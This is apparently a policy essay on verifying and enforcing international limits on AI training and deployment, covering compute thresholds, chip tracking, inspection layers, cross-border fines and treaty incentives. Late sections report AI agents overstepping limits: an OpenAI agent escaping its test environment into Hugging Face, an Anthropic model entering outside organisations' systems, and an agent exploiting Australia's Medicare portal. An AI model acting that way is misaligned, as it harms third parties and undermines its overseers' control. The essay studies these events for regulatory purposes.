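Regulators can't see a training run from outside, so they have to infer it from the chips. How hard this is depends on the limit. Koopmanschap and Barten compare four proposals to ban runs above a compute limit, with limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. If each H100 does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a fair guess for a well-run cluster, then 10,000 chips reach 10²⁵ FLOP in 29 days, and 1,000 chips reach 10²⁴ in the same time. A developer could therefore break the strictest limit in a building that satellites would probably miss. The loosest limit is much easier to police, because 10,000 chips would take eight years to reach it.

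A strict limit may still be necessary, especially as better methods let developers do more with less compute. But a government that sets one needs people and equipment inside data centres, as well as satellites, to detect breaches.

Scher and Thiergart (2024) warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that several clusters of perhaps 5,000 chips, at different sites, could together carry out a large run. They therefore recommend tracking chips instead of relying on finding secret data centres. That seems right to me only for chips that a regulator can follow from the factory.

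 Older chips still have to turn up somewhere, and for those the search for buildings goes on.

### Why publishing the weights ends control

Training produces a file of numbers, called the model's weights, and anyone who has the file can run the model. As long as the developer keeps the file private, customers use the model on the developer's computers. The developer can log what customers do, refuse requests, limit the number of copies and withdraw the model if it proves dangerous. A regulator can order the developer to do any of these things.

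All of that ends once the developer publishes the model file. Other people can then download it, run it on their own machines, and retrain it to remove its safeguards or strip out anything that identifies it. A court can order the developer to take down the original but cannot recall the copies. Deployment licences, agent registration and limits on copying then work only on people who choose to comply. The regulator still has some control over anyone who needs thousands of chips, a bank account or customers who insist on a registered supplier, but none over a small group that can do without them.

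Any rule about weights therefore has to apply before publication. Scher and Thiergart think that securing a model's weights inside a data centre and monitoring the data centre closely is promising. Governments are instead moving towards open release. According to the Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026), China wants the world to adopt its open-source models, and the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in September 2026 that the United States needs more of its own to counter them.

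### Which control points bear on displacement

A limit on training can stop careless developers from overtaking cautious ones, at least in building larger models, but it does much less for people who are losing their jobs to AI. Even if every government froze training, firms could keep replacing staff with the systems they already had, and would probably get better at it for years.

Protecting people requires limits on deployment, ownership or copying. Kulveit and colleagues recommend human oversight of critical decisions, which limits deployment, and restrictions on what AI systems may own. Carlsmith suggests limiting reproduction, which for software means limiting copying.

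Rules against replacing workers with AI are hard to police from a data centre. A power meter shows how hard the chips are working, but not whether the software is helping an accountant or replacing one. Most firms that replace staff also use too little compute for international inspectors to notice. Payrolls and tax returns would show more, and governments already collect them. Payments are a natural place to collect a tax on AI income, because there are few banks and they have to identify their customers. But a firm that runs its own agents makes no payment for their work, so the tax would have to fall on the firm's profits or its chips.

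Ownership may be easier to restrict than deployment. Land, shares and bank deposits belong to someone only because a registry, a bank or a court recognises the claim, so a state can refuse to recognise claims by AI systems. The obvious way round this is for a human to own the assets on paper and do what the software recommends.

Every running copy of an AI needs a computer, so a cap on chips also crudely caps the number of digital agents, or one day digital minds, that can run at once. It would slow the population explosion that Bostrom fears without anyone having to count minds. But it would not determine which kinds of mind got the chips, and more efficient software would let each chip run more of them.

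### Registering agents

To limit what agents do or own, a regulator has to know which agent acted and on whose behalf. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends giving agents unique identifiers, along with credentials that expire and that the agent cannot pass on. Customers could then check whom they were dealing with, and investigators could trace an action afterwards. *How to Count AIs* (2026) explains that if only licensed providers may offer agents in finance or medicine, customers must be able to tie every interaction to a licensed provider. The name an agent gives is not enough, because an agent that calls itself Claude may be working for someone other than Anthropic, which makes Claude.

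It is not obvious what counts as one agent. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) notes that two agents from the same release have the same hash of their weights, a kind of digital fingerprint, so the hash identifies the model but not the copy. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) therefore calls for identifiers that distinguish individual copies. Such identifiers matter greatly for a rule on copying, because a register of models would have a single entry whether a company ran ten copies or ten million.

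Owners also need a reason to register. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes Werbach's proposal, which is modelled on company law. Basic registration would give an agent a number. A higher tier would record its function, its data access and who is responsible for it, and would offer legal protections in return. The European Union already requires registration, but only for a narrow class of high-risk AI systems. According to *AI Identity* (2026), no jurisdiction has a liability framework for autonomous agents, and no technical standard covers the whole process by which people and agents delegate tasks. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) said it was too early to tell whether identity schemes would work at scale.

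China is attempting this nationally. In May 2026, the government announced plans for a platform that would give AI agents digital IDs, with compulsory filing and product recalls in high-risk sectors such as healthcare, according to City News Service's *China Unveils First Comprehensive AI Agent Regulations*. Seven national standards followed in June. They cover how agents identify themselves, find one another and use outside tools (Li, 2026, *China unveils national AI agent standards to accelerate interoperable AI ecosystem*).

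In *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents*, He, Shan and colleagues (2026) describe the identity system their organisations built. The Ministry of Public Security knows who a person is but not which agents they own. A second agency, the State Information Center, can link an agent to a pseudonym but not to a name. Businesses that deal with the agent learn neither. To find the owner, a legal authority has to compel both agencies to hand over their records. The paper acknowledges that the system has no mathematical safeguard against abuse, and that a state able to compel both agencies can identify anyone.

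They planned a public launch for the third quarter of 2026 and gave no results from actual use. Their design also has gaps that would make displacement harder to control. Some sub-agents inherit their parent's registration, so there may be far fewer registrations than agents at work. Services can choose to accept agents without credentials, and the registered owner may be a front for someone else. A foreign government would also have little trust in a register that the Chinese police help to run.

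### What inspectors could measure

Verification is the means by which one party checks that another is keeping an agreement. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research institute RAND, look at how states could verify rules on AI that uses thousands of chips for several months. Each state would declare its large clusters and what it used them for. Inspectors would then have to establish that:

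- the declared work really took place as described;
- that work complied with the rules;
- the declared data centres did no other large-scale work in secret;
- no large clusters existed outside the declaration.

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle do all of this alone.

| Layer | What it measures | What it could give away | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
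| Security features in the chips | The code, data and models that the chips ran | Almost everything, if the security fails | Basic versions exist; versions that could withstand a hostile state need major work |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips or servers | Models and data, unless a sealed computer analyses them | Research; the strongest taps need redesigned hardware |
| Physical sensors | Power use, temperature and electromagnetic signals | Little directly, but the checks also use code and data | Simple sensors, unfinished methods of analysis |
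| Whistleblowers | What employees know | Trade secrets, if reports stray from the breach | Could start soon |
| Interviews | What employees reveal, including by accident | The same | Could start soon |
| National intelligence | Whatever spies and intercepts turn up | Potentially anything, without consent | Already operating |

The on-chip layer gives the clearest view but is the hardest to trust, because the inspected state may control both the chips and the factory that made them. Security researchers have repeatedly broken leading manufacturers' protections, and engineers usually can't repair a hardware flaw after the chip leaves the factory. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

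Separate devices avoid some of these problems, since both sides can inspect a simple sensor and attach it to existing chips. The sensors show only how much work the chips did, so inspectors would also re-run random parts of the declared work to check whether the results matched. Small violations could still fall within the margin of error and go undetected.

States will not hand over their most valuable models to be checked, so the re-running has to happen somewhere both sides trust. Baker and colleagues suggest a jointly guarded computer that the inspectors would supply and operate, while the inspected state controlled what left the building, ideally no more than a pass or a fail. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a more recent approach, which records the traffic between a data centre and the outside world without needing a processor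 that both sides trust. This provides raw evidence of how the chips were used, but inspectors would still need other methods to judge whether that use was allowed.

Scher and Thiergart focus more on what inspectors could do straight away. They could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. Inspectors would then know how many chips a country has, but not what they are being used for. Another option is to give each group of, say, 128 chips fast connections within the group and a very slow one to everything else. The group could still answer users' questions but could not usefully join a large training run, and nobody would have to look at the code. They think engineers could do this with small changes to existing equipment.

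Most of the other options Baker and colleagues describe need years of research. One exception is a secure processor, attached to each AI chip, that checks what the chip does. In November 2024 they estimated that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years. But funding was modest. They mention $4.1 million in grants for this kind of device in 2024, and $2 million to $10 million expected for a wider range of hardware in 2025.

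Employees are the easiest source of evidence. OpenAI credited 287 people with work on its GPT-4 model, and Google DeepMind credited 1,254 with work on Gemini, so a secret project of that size would have many potential witnesses. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, relies on whistleblowers for information that foreign inspectors could not otherwise get, and uses interviews mainly as spot checks. But a determined state could use a small, loyal and closely watched team. Baker and colleagues add that AI may reduce the number of people such a project needs. If it does, competitive displacement would also leave fewer potential witnesses.

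### Combining the checks

Suppose that a state hides a cluster of chips while four checks look for it: chip tracking, satellite images, whistleblowers and foreign intelligence. Suppose also that each has a 30 per cent chance of finding the cluster within a year. These figures are invented. If the checks succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is

P = 1 − (1 − 0.3)⁴ = 0.76

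Four poor checks make one fairly good one. But a single precaution may defeat several of them. A small team at an underground site, using chips bought before tracking began, might escape all four. Let q be the chance that the project is hidden this well. To keep each check's overall success rate at 30 per cent, its chance of finding a less well hidden project must be 0.3/(1 − q), and the combined chance becomes

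P = (1 − q) × [1 − (1 − 0.3/(1 − q))⁴]

| Chance that all four fail together (q) | Chance of detection in a year |
|---|---|
| 0% | 76% |
| 25% | 65% |
| 50% | 49% |
| 70% | 30% |

Each check is equally good on its own in every row of the table. If the chance of detection falls from 76 to 49 per cent, the penalty must rise by more than half to deter the same cheat. Adding more checks with the same weakness won't help much, because the combined chance of detection can never exceed 1 − q. A regulator should pay for checks that fail for different reasons, even if each is mediocre. The formula does underestimate detection in one respect, because it leaves out the ways checks can help one another. Baker and colleagues point out that tampering with a chip or a sensor requires people, any of whom may report it.

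A cheat will also choose the route least likely to be detected. If inspectors would catch 95 per cent of secret work in declared data centres but only 49 per cent of hidden clusters, the cheat will hide a cluster, so the chance of catching it is 49 per cent. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail before the monitoring of known ones, but they found that eight proposals for AI agreements focus more on the monitoring.

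Whether a 76 per cent chance of discovery a year is good enough depends on how quickly the damage happens. If that chance is spread evenly over the year, the four independent checks have only an 11 per cent chance of finding the cluster during a 29-day training run. If the developer then publishes the weights, finding the cluster in the second month is too late. The regulator's best chance to find it is earlier, while the state is collecting chips and putting up the building. Two years of preparation would raise the chance of discovery to 94 per cent, if the checks work as well on a building site as on a finished data centre.

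Gradual displacement gives inspectors more time to detect a breach. Rule-breakers who start with 5 per cent of the world's chips, and whose growth rate is 100 percentage points higher than everyone else's, need 2.9 years to reach half. The chance of escaping four independent checks for that long is under 2 per cent. If there is a 25 per cent chance that the project is permanently hidden from all four checks, the chance of escape remains about 25 per cent however long the inspectors look. But an actor acquiring half the world's computing power has to buy chips, use electricity and sell something, so it would find it very hard to stay hidden. Verification is therefore better suited to stopping a slow takeover of the market than a single dangerous training run.

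### Whether anyone can verify Chinese compliance

David Sacks, who advises President Trump on AI, told Fox News in September 2026 that China had already rejected a slowdown and that any promise it made would be impossible to check. "In this case, we don't have trust and we can't verify," he said, contrasting AI with nuclear arms during the Cold War.

He is right about some agreements. Satellites and intelligence alone could not enforce a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, because a training run of that size would fit in a building too small for them to detect. Koopmanschap and Barten go further, saying that nobody can rule out deliberately hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. They did not examine how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement, and they warn that politics may become an obstacle before technology does. Baker and colleagues also expect that states could get around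 the technical layers until research progresses substantially.

As a general claim, though, "we can't verify" is too strong. Scher and Thiergart, writing with the United States and China in mind, conclude that both could probably verify many kinds of agreement, even at short notice, if their leaders were committed and let inspectors in. Hiding 100,000 chips is difficult, so a limit that could be broken in a reasonable time only with that many chips would be worth checking. Both countries would have to open their data centres and domestic chip factories to inspectors. Sacks may think that neither will agree, but that is a prediction about governments rather than a technical limit.

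Newer work supports neither side completely. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check limits on AI research, including some for finding covert projects. Such limits matter because research can make a small hidden cluster more dangerous. But the methods listed do not yet amount to a working inspection system, and most of the technical ones have yet to be proven against attack by a capable state.

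Sacks has not always asked for this much certainty. Fox Business' *Ex-White House 'AI czar' says US, China could find AI common ground* reports that in May 2026 he thought the US and China might agree on cyber standards, and that he cited their 2024 agreement to keep AI away from nuclear weapons systems as a success. That promise would be much harder to check than a limit on large data centres, because a small model inside a military network might be enough to break it.

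The distrust is mutual. The Associated Press quoted an account linked to Chinese state media as saying that substantive talks could begin only after the United States had shown that safety rules bind its own companies. Counting the chips in one large data centre in each country would be a modest way to test both positions, and according to Scher and Thiergart, inspectors already know how to do it.

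## Making penalties reach firms in other countries

If inspectors find that a foreign developer skipped its safety tests, the regulator still has to complete five steps before the developer loses any money.

| Step | What the regulator needs | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Jurisdiction | A law that covers the foreign firm, usually because it sells or does harm in the country | The firm does neither, or the law exempts what it did |
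| Evidence | Logs, test results and witnesses, mostly abroad | The firm refuses, delays or answers selectively |
| Decision | A finding that survives appeal | The case drags on for years, or the government fears retaliation |
| Recognition | A court in the firm's own country that will enforce the fine | Courts rarely collect another state's fines |
| Collection | Money, property or sales within reach | The firm has none there |

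Courts often enforce foreign judgments in private disputes, such as an unpaid bill, but they generally won't collect a foreign government's fines. The US Supreme Court took this view as early as 1825, and the model law that most American states use for foreign money judgments leaves out fines and penalties. A foreign regulator that fines an American firm therefore usually has to collect from assets the firm holds outside the United States.

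If each step had an 80 per cent chance of success, independently of the others, the regulator would collect a fine for only a third of the breaches it detected. In Han and colleagues' model of an ordinary market, a regulator that catches one breach in five can deter cheating with a fine of 7. If two thirds of its cases failed before it collected the fine, it would need a fine of about 21. In practice, the steps tend to succeed or fail together. A firm with a large business in the regulator's country answers letters, appears in court and pays because it wants to keep selling there, while a firm with no business there can ignore the procedure.

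### Clearview AI

Clearview AI, an American company, has copied billions of photographs of faces from the internet and sells police forces a tool for searching them. Five European privacy authorities fined it for using photographs of their residents this way without a lawful reason.

| Country | Year | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | 2022 | €20 million |
| United Kingdom | 2022 | £7.5 million |
| Greece | 2022 | €20 million |
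| France | 2022 | €20 million, plus €5.2 million in 2023 for disobeying the order |
| Netherlands | 2024 | €30.5 million |

The fines from the four EU countries total €95.7 million, and none of the authorities has reported receiving any of it. Clearview has no office in the EU and says it has no customers there. Its chief legal officer called the Dutch decision unenforceable, which so far appears to be true.

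In October 2023 a tribunal cancelled the British fine against Clearview for lack of jurisdiction. Clearview's customers were foreign police and security agencies, and the tribunal took their work to be outside the scope of British data protection law. The Upper Tribunal reversed this in October 2025. It held that a private company does not share its customers' exemption, and it sent the case back to the lower tribunal to decide the rest of Clearview's appeal. The ruling should help British regulators claim jurisdiction over firms with no office or customers in the country, but to enforce a fine they would still have to find assets to seize.

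Clearview never objected to the Dutch decision and so lost its right to appeal, but the Dutch authority still collected no money. The authority then said it was investigating whether it could hold the company's directors personally liable. In October 2025 the campaign group noyb took a similar approach, filing a criminal complaint in Austria against Clearview and its managers. Personal liability may matter to managers who want to travel to Europe, even if their company has no offices or assets there.

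Regulators can also penalize a foreign firm's local customers. Sweden's privacy authority fined the Swedish police 2.5 million kronor in 2021 for using Clearview, and a police force can't move abroad to avoid the fine. Such penalties keep a foreign product out of the country, but Clearview could operate without European customers and kept the photographs.

American claimants did better because their courts could reach Clearview. In March 2025 a federal judge approved a settlement of claims that relied mainly on an Illinois privacy law. Clearview could not afford a large cash payment, so the claimants got a 23 per cent stake in the company, worth about $52 million at the time.

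### How the EU AI Act reaches foreign developers

Most large AI developers, unlike Clearview, want European customers, and the EU's AI Act relies on this. The Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company has its headquarters. General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, can do many different tasks. Most developers outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it whom the regulator can contact.

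Developers of general-purpose models must respect copyright and publish a summary of their training data, and most must also document how the model works. Developers of models powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk must also test them, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that these extra duties still apply when a developer publishes the model's weights, and that Chinese companies were among the first to receive questions from the European Commission.

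The Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their developers.

The Commission's AI Office starts gathering evidence from abroad by requesting it. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that each request must set a deadline and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. If the answers are not good enough, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself without needing foreign police to search the developer's offices.

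But the developer still decides what to record, and a fine for lying deters it only if someone can detect the lie. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter in which several campaign groups and researchers complain that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to check developers' claims, such as how much compute they used.

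The Commission can collect a fine more easily than the privacy authorities that pursued Clearview could. It imposes the fine itself, subject to review by the EU's courts, and national courts in every member state must enforce it. If the developer has property in the EU, or customers there who owe it money, no American or Chinese judge has to agree.

### What the largest fine is worth

The maximum fine for breaking the rules on general-purpose models is 3 per cent of worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage gives the higher amount when turnover is above €500 million, so a developer with a turnover of €20 billion faces a fine of at most €600 million.

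Suppose this developer skips three months of testing, launches its next model three months early, and earns an extra €500 million in profit (an invented figure) for each month of lead. The lead is then worth €1.5 billion, two and a half times the largest fine. Even if the Commission caught every such developer and imposed the largest fine, it would offset only 36 days of the extra profit. If half of these breaches ended in that fine, the expected penalty would offset 18 days.

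Above a turnover of €500 million, the size of the developer makes no difference to this calculation. Let m be the length of the lead in months, g the extra profit from each month of lead as a share of monthly turnover, and p the chance that a breach ends in the maximum fine. Three per cent of a year's turnover is 36 per cent of a month's, so the fine deters cheating only if

m × g ≤ 0.36p

For the penalty to deter a firm with a three-month lead and certain punishment, the extra profit from being ahead would have to be no more than 12 per cent of monthly turnover. In the example it is 30 per cent.

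The maximum fine is also based on turnover in the previous financial year, so a developer whose turnover has since tripled pays at most 1 per cent of its current turnover. But for a start-up with a turnover of €10 million, a fine of €15 million would be a year and a half's income. It would probably bankrupt the start-up, and the Commission might not collect much.

Taking the model off the market could cost a large developer far more than a fine. If the developer in the example earns a fifth of its turnover in the EU, it would lose €4 billion a year in sales, nearly seven times the largest fine. It would lose less in profit, because it would save some running costs. But the restriction can continue until the developer complies, which removes the temptation to break the rules and accept the penalty.

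But the threat of losing the European market deters a developer only as much as the developer values that market. A developer that expects a decisive lead may prefer to leave. It could also sell Europeans an older model and keep its best one in-house to speed up its own research. The Commission may also be slow to withdraw a model, because doing so would immediately hurt European firms that have built their products on it.

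A regulator can sometimes block a seller that has no assets in the country by going through companies that do. On 2 December 2026 the EU began to ban AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover. Many of the firms behind such apps may be hard to find, but Google, Apple and Meta all have large European businesses to protect. The Commission asked these three companies on the day the ban began what they were doing to keep the apps off their services, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

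In January 2025, Italy's privacy authority ordered DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, to stop processing Italians' data after the company told the authority that European law did not apply to it. DeepSeek's app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores the same week. But DeepSeek publishes the weights of its models, so Italians could still run them on computers other than DeepSeek's.

### Enforcement up to December 2026

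The Commission used its new powers within a month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first requests to 24 August, while Mondaq gives 29 August. Some went to the developers of the most advanced models and asked about safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. Others, according to Mondaq, went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data.

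The first serious test concerns two incidents from the summer, when an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model got into the systems of three outside organisations. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, relays a Euronews report that both companies voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. By late November it had sent follow-up questions. Uuk reports that the Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had since changed.

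In early December, Mint's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, a Bloomberg story based on unnamed sources, reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. Four months after gaining its powers, the Commission had questioned both companies and fined neither. Four months is not slow for a European investigation, but it is already longer than the lead in the example above.

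The case may still fail on jurisdiction. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and Constantin reports that lawyers think it therefore doesn't cover such testing. Bloomberg's sources say the Commission could get around the exemption by treating the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, also says the rules cover a model's whole life cycle.

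If the lawyers are right, the gap is large for a rule against displacement, because developers build much of their lead before release and an agent that breaks into a company does the same damage whether or not it is on sale. The simplest fix would be to end the exemption once a model can reach outside systems. Developers could still run dangerous experiments on isolated systems, but they would be held responsible if the isolation failed.

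The decision step is difficult because a developer's home government can threaten tariffs or other retaliation far larger than the fine. The Commission then has to consider how the case would harm Europe as well as whether the developer broke the law. President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, and Mint reports that formal proceedings could increase tensions with the United States.

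### An agent in Australia's Medicare portal

Digital agents can cross borders without their developers intending it. Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the breach from emails and text messages the government later released to parliament.

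The agent was internal to OpenAI and lacked the safeguards of the company's public models. It had tried and failed to get unpublished data from another Australian health agency. It then found a way, without an account or password, to make the Medicare server carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page. It read parts of the program's files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had read patient records, and the deputy prime minister called the impact relatively minor.

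Nobody in Australia noticed the intrusion. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI began reviewing billions of past agent runs. It found the intrusion during that review and had recorded it internally by 12 August. It told Australia on 10 September, 83 days after the intrusion, by emailing an address the public uses to report security flaws.

Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, first saw the email almost 36 hours later and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The office of the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, heard of it only nine days after the email arrived. Albanese complained about OpenAI's delay, but Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that he also wanted investigators to find out why the government's own systems had missed the intrusion.

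Jurisdiction should have been easy to establish because the computer belonged to an Australian agency, but it was hard to identify anyone who had committed a crime. Blaine Hattie, a lawyer interviewed in Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026), pointed to the federal offence of unauthorised access to restricted data but would not say whether OpenAI had committed it. An AI agent is not a legal person, so it cannot have intent or knowledge in law. A prosecutor would have to prove that the company had them, which Hattie thought would be very difficult when nobody had directed or foreseen what the agent did.

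Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, thought Australia should prosecute anyway, as it would prosecute a human hacker. Australia has not done so. According to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, an aggregator's account, the federal police opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, and OpenAI was unlikely to face any consequences. OpenAI apologised and, according to The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026), promised an Australian task force to prevent further attacks.

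Canberra did have something to bargain with. TimesLIVE's *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both had partnerships with planned Australian data centres that were waiting for government clearance. A government can make that clearance depend on a company's conduct without proving what the company knew. But it would need to announce this in advance, or the condition will look like an improvised punishment of foreign companies. Australia's relations with Washington were already strained by its rules for social media companies.

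In November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review into the incident. It plans a regulator with the power to test models and penalise developers, and it is considering making it a crime to fail to prevent an AI system from causing serious harm. Under a similar British offence, a company is guilty if someone working for it pays a bribe for its benefit, unless it can show it had adequate procedures to prevent this. If such a law applied to AI agents, prosecutors would no longer have to show that anyone meant the agent to break in.

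The review also recommended requiring companies to report AI breaches, with some protection from penalties for those that report promptly. According to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*, OpenAI and Anthropic both told parliament they would welcome a reporting law and acknowledged that they currently decide for themselves whether to notify a victim.

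It makes sense to penalise companies less for intrusions they report themselves. If victims would discover only one intrusion in twenty on their own, a company that hides one has a 5 per cent chance of being punished. The penalty for a hidden intrusion would then have to be at least twenty times the penalty for a reported one, or the company would do better to keep quiet. The company should still have to cover the victim's losses, or it could escape the cost of careless testing by reporting the intrusion.

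### When the owner cannot pay

OpenAI is easy to identify and could afford a large fine. Other agents may have owners whom nobody can trace or who have no money.

Strict liability makes the owner pay for any damage, even if the owner wasn't careless. This removes the need to prove what somebody knew, but it doesn't help much against an owner with few assets. Suppose an agent has a 1 per cent chance of causing €100 million of damage, and a safeguard costing €50,000 would remove the risk. The expected damage is €1 million, so the safeguard is well worth buying. But an owner with only €1 million can lose no more than that, so its expected loss is €10,000, and it saves €40,000 on average by going without the safeguard.

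A richer rival would buy the safeguard and so have higher costs. Strict liability can therefore help careless firms with few assets displace careful, solvent ones. It also gives large developers a reason to put their riskiest agents into subsidiaries with almost no assets.

Compulsory insurance can correct this if the cover is large enough. An insurer liable for the full €100 million would have to charge at least €1 million for the unprotected agent but could charge far less once the owner had bought the safeguard, which gives the owner a good reason to buy it. But the insurer has to be able to tell safe agents from dangerous ones, and nobody has long experience of the damage agents do.

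Insurers also rely on customers having accidents at different times, but a million copies of one model might fail in the same way on the same day. The United States faced a similar problem with nuclear power. Each reactor operator buys private insurance up to a limit, and if the damages from an accident exceed it, all the operators contribute to a common pool. The law caps their total liability, so the public still bears part of the risk of a very large accident.

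The threat of losing a licence can deter even an owner with no savings, if it has a profitable business to keep. Withdrawing the licence also stops the agent from doing more damage, which neither liability nor insurance does directly. But it compensates nobody, and the threat doesn't deter an owner that was about to go bankrupt or never had a licence.

| | Owner cannot pay | Nobody can find the owner | Owner is abroad |
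|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | Victim gets whatever assets there are | Victim gets nothing unless the law makes someone else liable | Works if the owner has assets within reach |
| Compulsory insurance | Insurer pays up to the limit | Works only if the agent is traceable to a policy | Works if the insurer is within reach |
| Licence withdrawal | Owner loses future income | Licensed services can refuse the agent | Owner loses that market |

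If an agent has no traceable owner, the law could hold responsible the company that hosts the model or rents out the computers. These companies have addresses and can switch the agent off. The EU already has a similar rule for defective products. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, an injured person can claim from the importer or the manufacturer's representative. A revised directive extends these rules to software, including AI, for products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. The directive covers only harm to individuals, so a government agency could not use it to recover the cost of a break-in.

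An industry fund could pay the remaining victims. British motor insurers already finance one for people injured by uninsured or untraced drivers. But careful owners would then pay for the damage careless ones do, which adds to the cost of complying. The fund should therefore try to recover its money whenever investigators later identify an owner.

A country could combine these measures by licensing foreign developers only if they hold insurance with a company inside its borders. The money would then be in the country before anything went wrong, and no foreign court would have to help collect it. Nobody could impose this condition on an agent running from published weights on a private computer in another country. A fund might compensate the agent's victims, but it would give the person running the agent no more reason to be careful.

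## Getting rival states to join and to keep the rule

If every country had the same rule and enforced it at home, fines would be much easier to collect abroad, and developers would gain nothing by moving. Even if every government preferred this to having no rule, they could still fail to bring it about.

### Why states that would all gain may still fail to agree

Suppose two states, A and B, each decide whether to make their AI developers take precautions. The table shows what each state gets per year, with A's result first. The numbers are invented.

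| | B keeps the rule | B breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the rule | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A breaks it | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each state gets 3 if both keep the rule and 1 if both break it, so both would rather keep it together. But whatever B does, A gets 1 more by breaking the rule, and the same is true of B, so both break it. When many states are involved, staying out of the rule is called free riding, because a state that stays out still benefits from the others' restraint.

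A penalty can make keeping the rule each state's best choice. If inspectors catch half of all breaches and the penalty is 4, a state that breaks the rule gains 1 but loses 2 on average in penalties.

Verification can help even when nobody imposes a penalty, because a state that discovers cheating can respond by dropping the rule too. Suppose each state looks ten years ahead and expects a total benefit of 30 if both keep the rule. A state that cheats gets 4 a year until the other finds out and 1 a year afterwards. If detection takes six years, the cheating state ends up with 28, less than if it had complied. But if two years of cheating were enough for a permanent lead, it would get 4 a year for the whole decade, and inspectors would have to catch it before the two years were up.

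Side payments help when a state has too little to gain from the rule. If B instead gets only 0.5 when both states comply, 2 when it alone cheats and 1 when both break the rule, it will refuse to join. If A gets 6 when both comply, it can pay B 2 a year for verified compliance, which leaves B with 2.5 and A with 4. The payment has to be more than 1.5 to make complying better than cheating. If inspectors miss half of B's breaches, the payment has to be more than 3, because B will often collect it while cheating. The International Atomic Energy Agency already offers something similar. Assadi notes that it helps countries with civilian nuclear power and withholds that help from those it finds are trying to build weapons.

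States may also fail to agree because each knows things the other does not. Suppose the winner of an AI race between states A and B gets a prize worth 100, and racing costs each state 15. If both think A has a 60 per cent chance of winning, A expects 45 from racing and B expects 25. That adds up to 70, so they could split the 100 in many ways that leave both better off. But if each privately thinks its own chance is 70 per cent, each expects 55, and no split of the 100 can satisfy both.

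Rival states could compare evidence, but sharing it may give away something valuable. Assadi points out that the United States would struggle to prove that its nuclear forces could survive a first strike without revealing information that makes them easier to destroy. An AI developer might likewise give away its methods by proving how good its unreleased model is. Assadi hopes that zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a claim without revealing anything else, will eventually help. A reliable lie detector could similarly let a leader prove their determination, but nobody has invented one.

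Even states that agree on the facts may not believe each other's promises. Companies sign contracts because courts enforce them, but no court can force a great power to keep an agreement. The problem is worst when an agreement would change which state is stronger. A state that gives up its lead in AI has less to bargain with afterward, and its rival can't prove in advance that it won't take advantage of this.

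### Treaties that enforce themselves

A self-enforcing agreement is a treaty whose members each do better by staying in and complying than by leaving or cheating, with no higher authority to compel them. The economist Scott Barrett developed the theory for environmental treaties, first in a 1994 paper and most fully in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003).

One simple version has 20 identical states. Each state that complies bears a cost and provides a benefit of 1 to every state, including itself. If the cost is 3.5, a treaty with four members is stable. Each member receives 4, for a net gain of 0.5. If one left, the other three would stop complying because they would receive only 3, less than their cost, and the state that left would get nothing. A treaty with five members is not stable, because a state that leaves still receives 4 from the remaining members, while staying would give it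 a net gain of only 1.5.

| Cost of complying | Members | Gain per member | Gain per outsider | Gain per state if all 20 complied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
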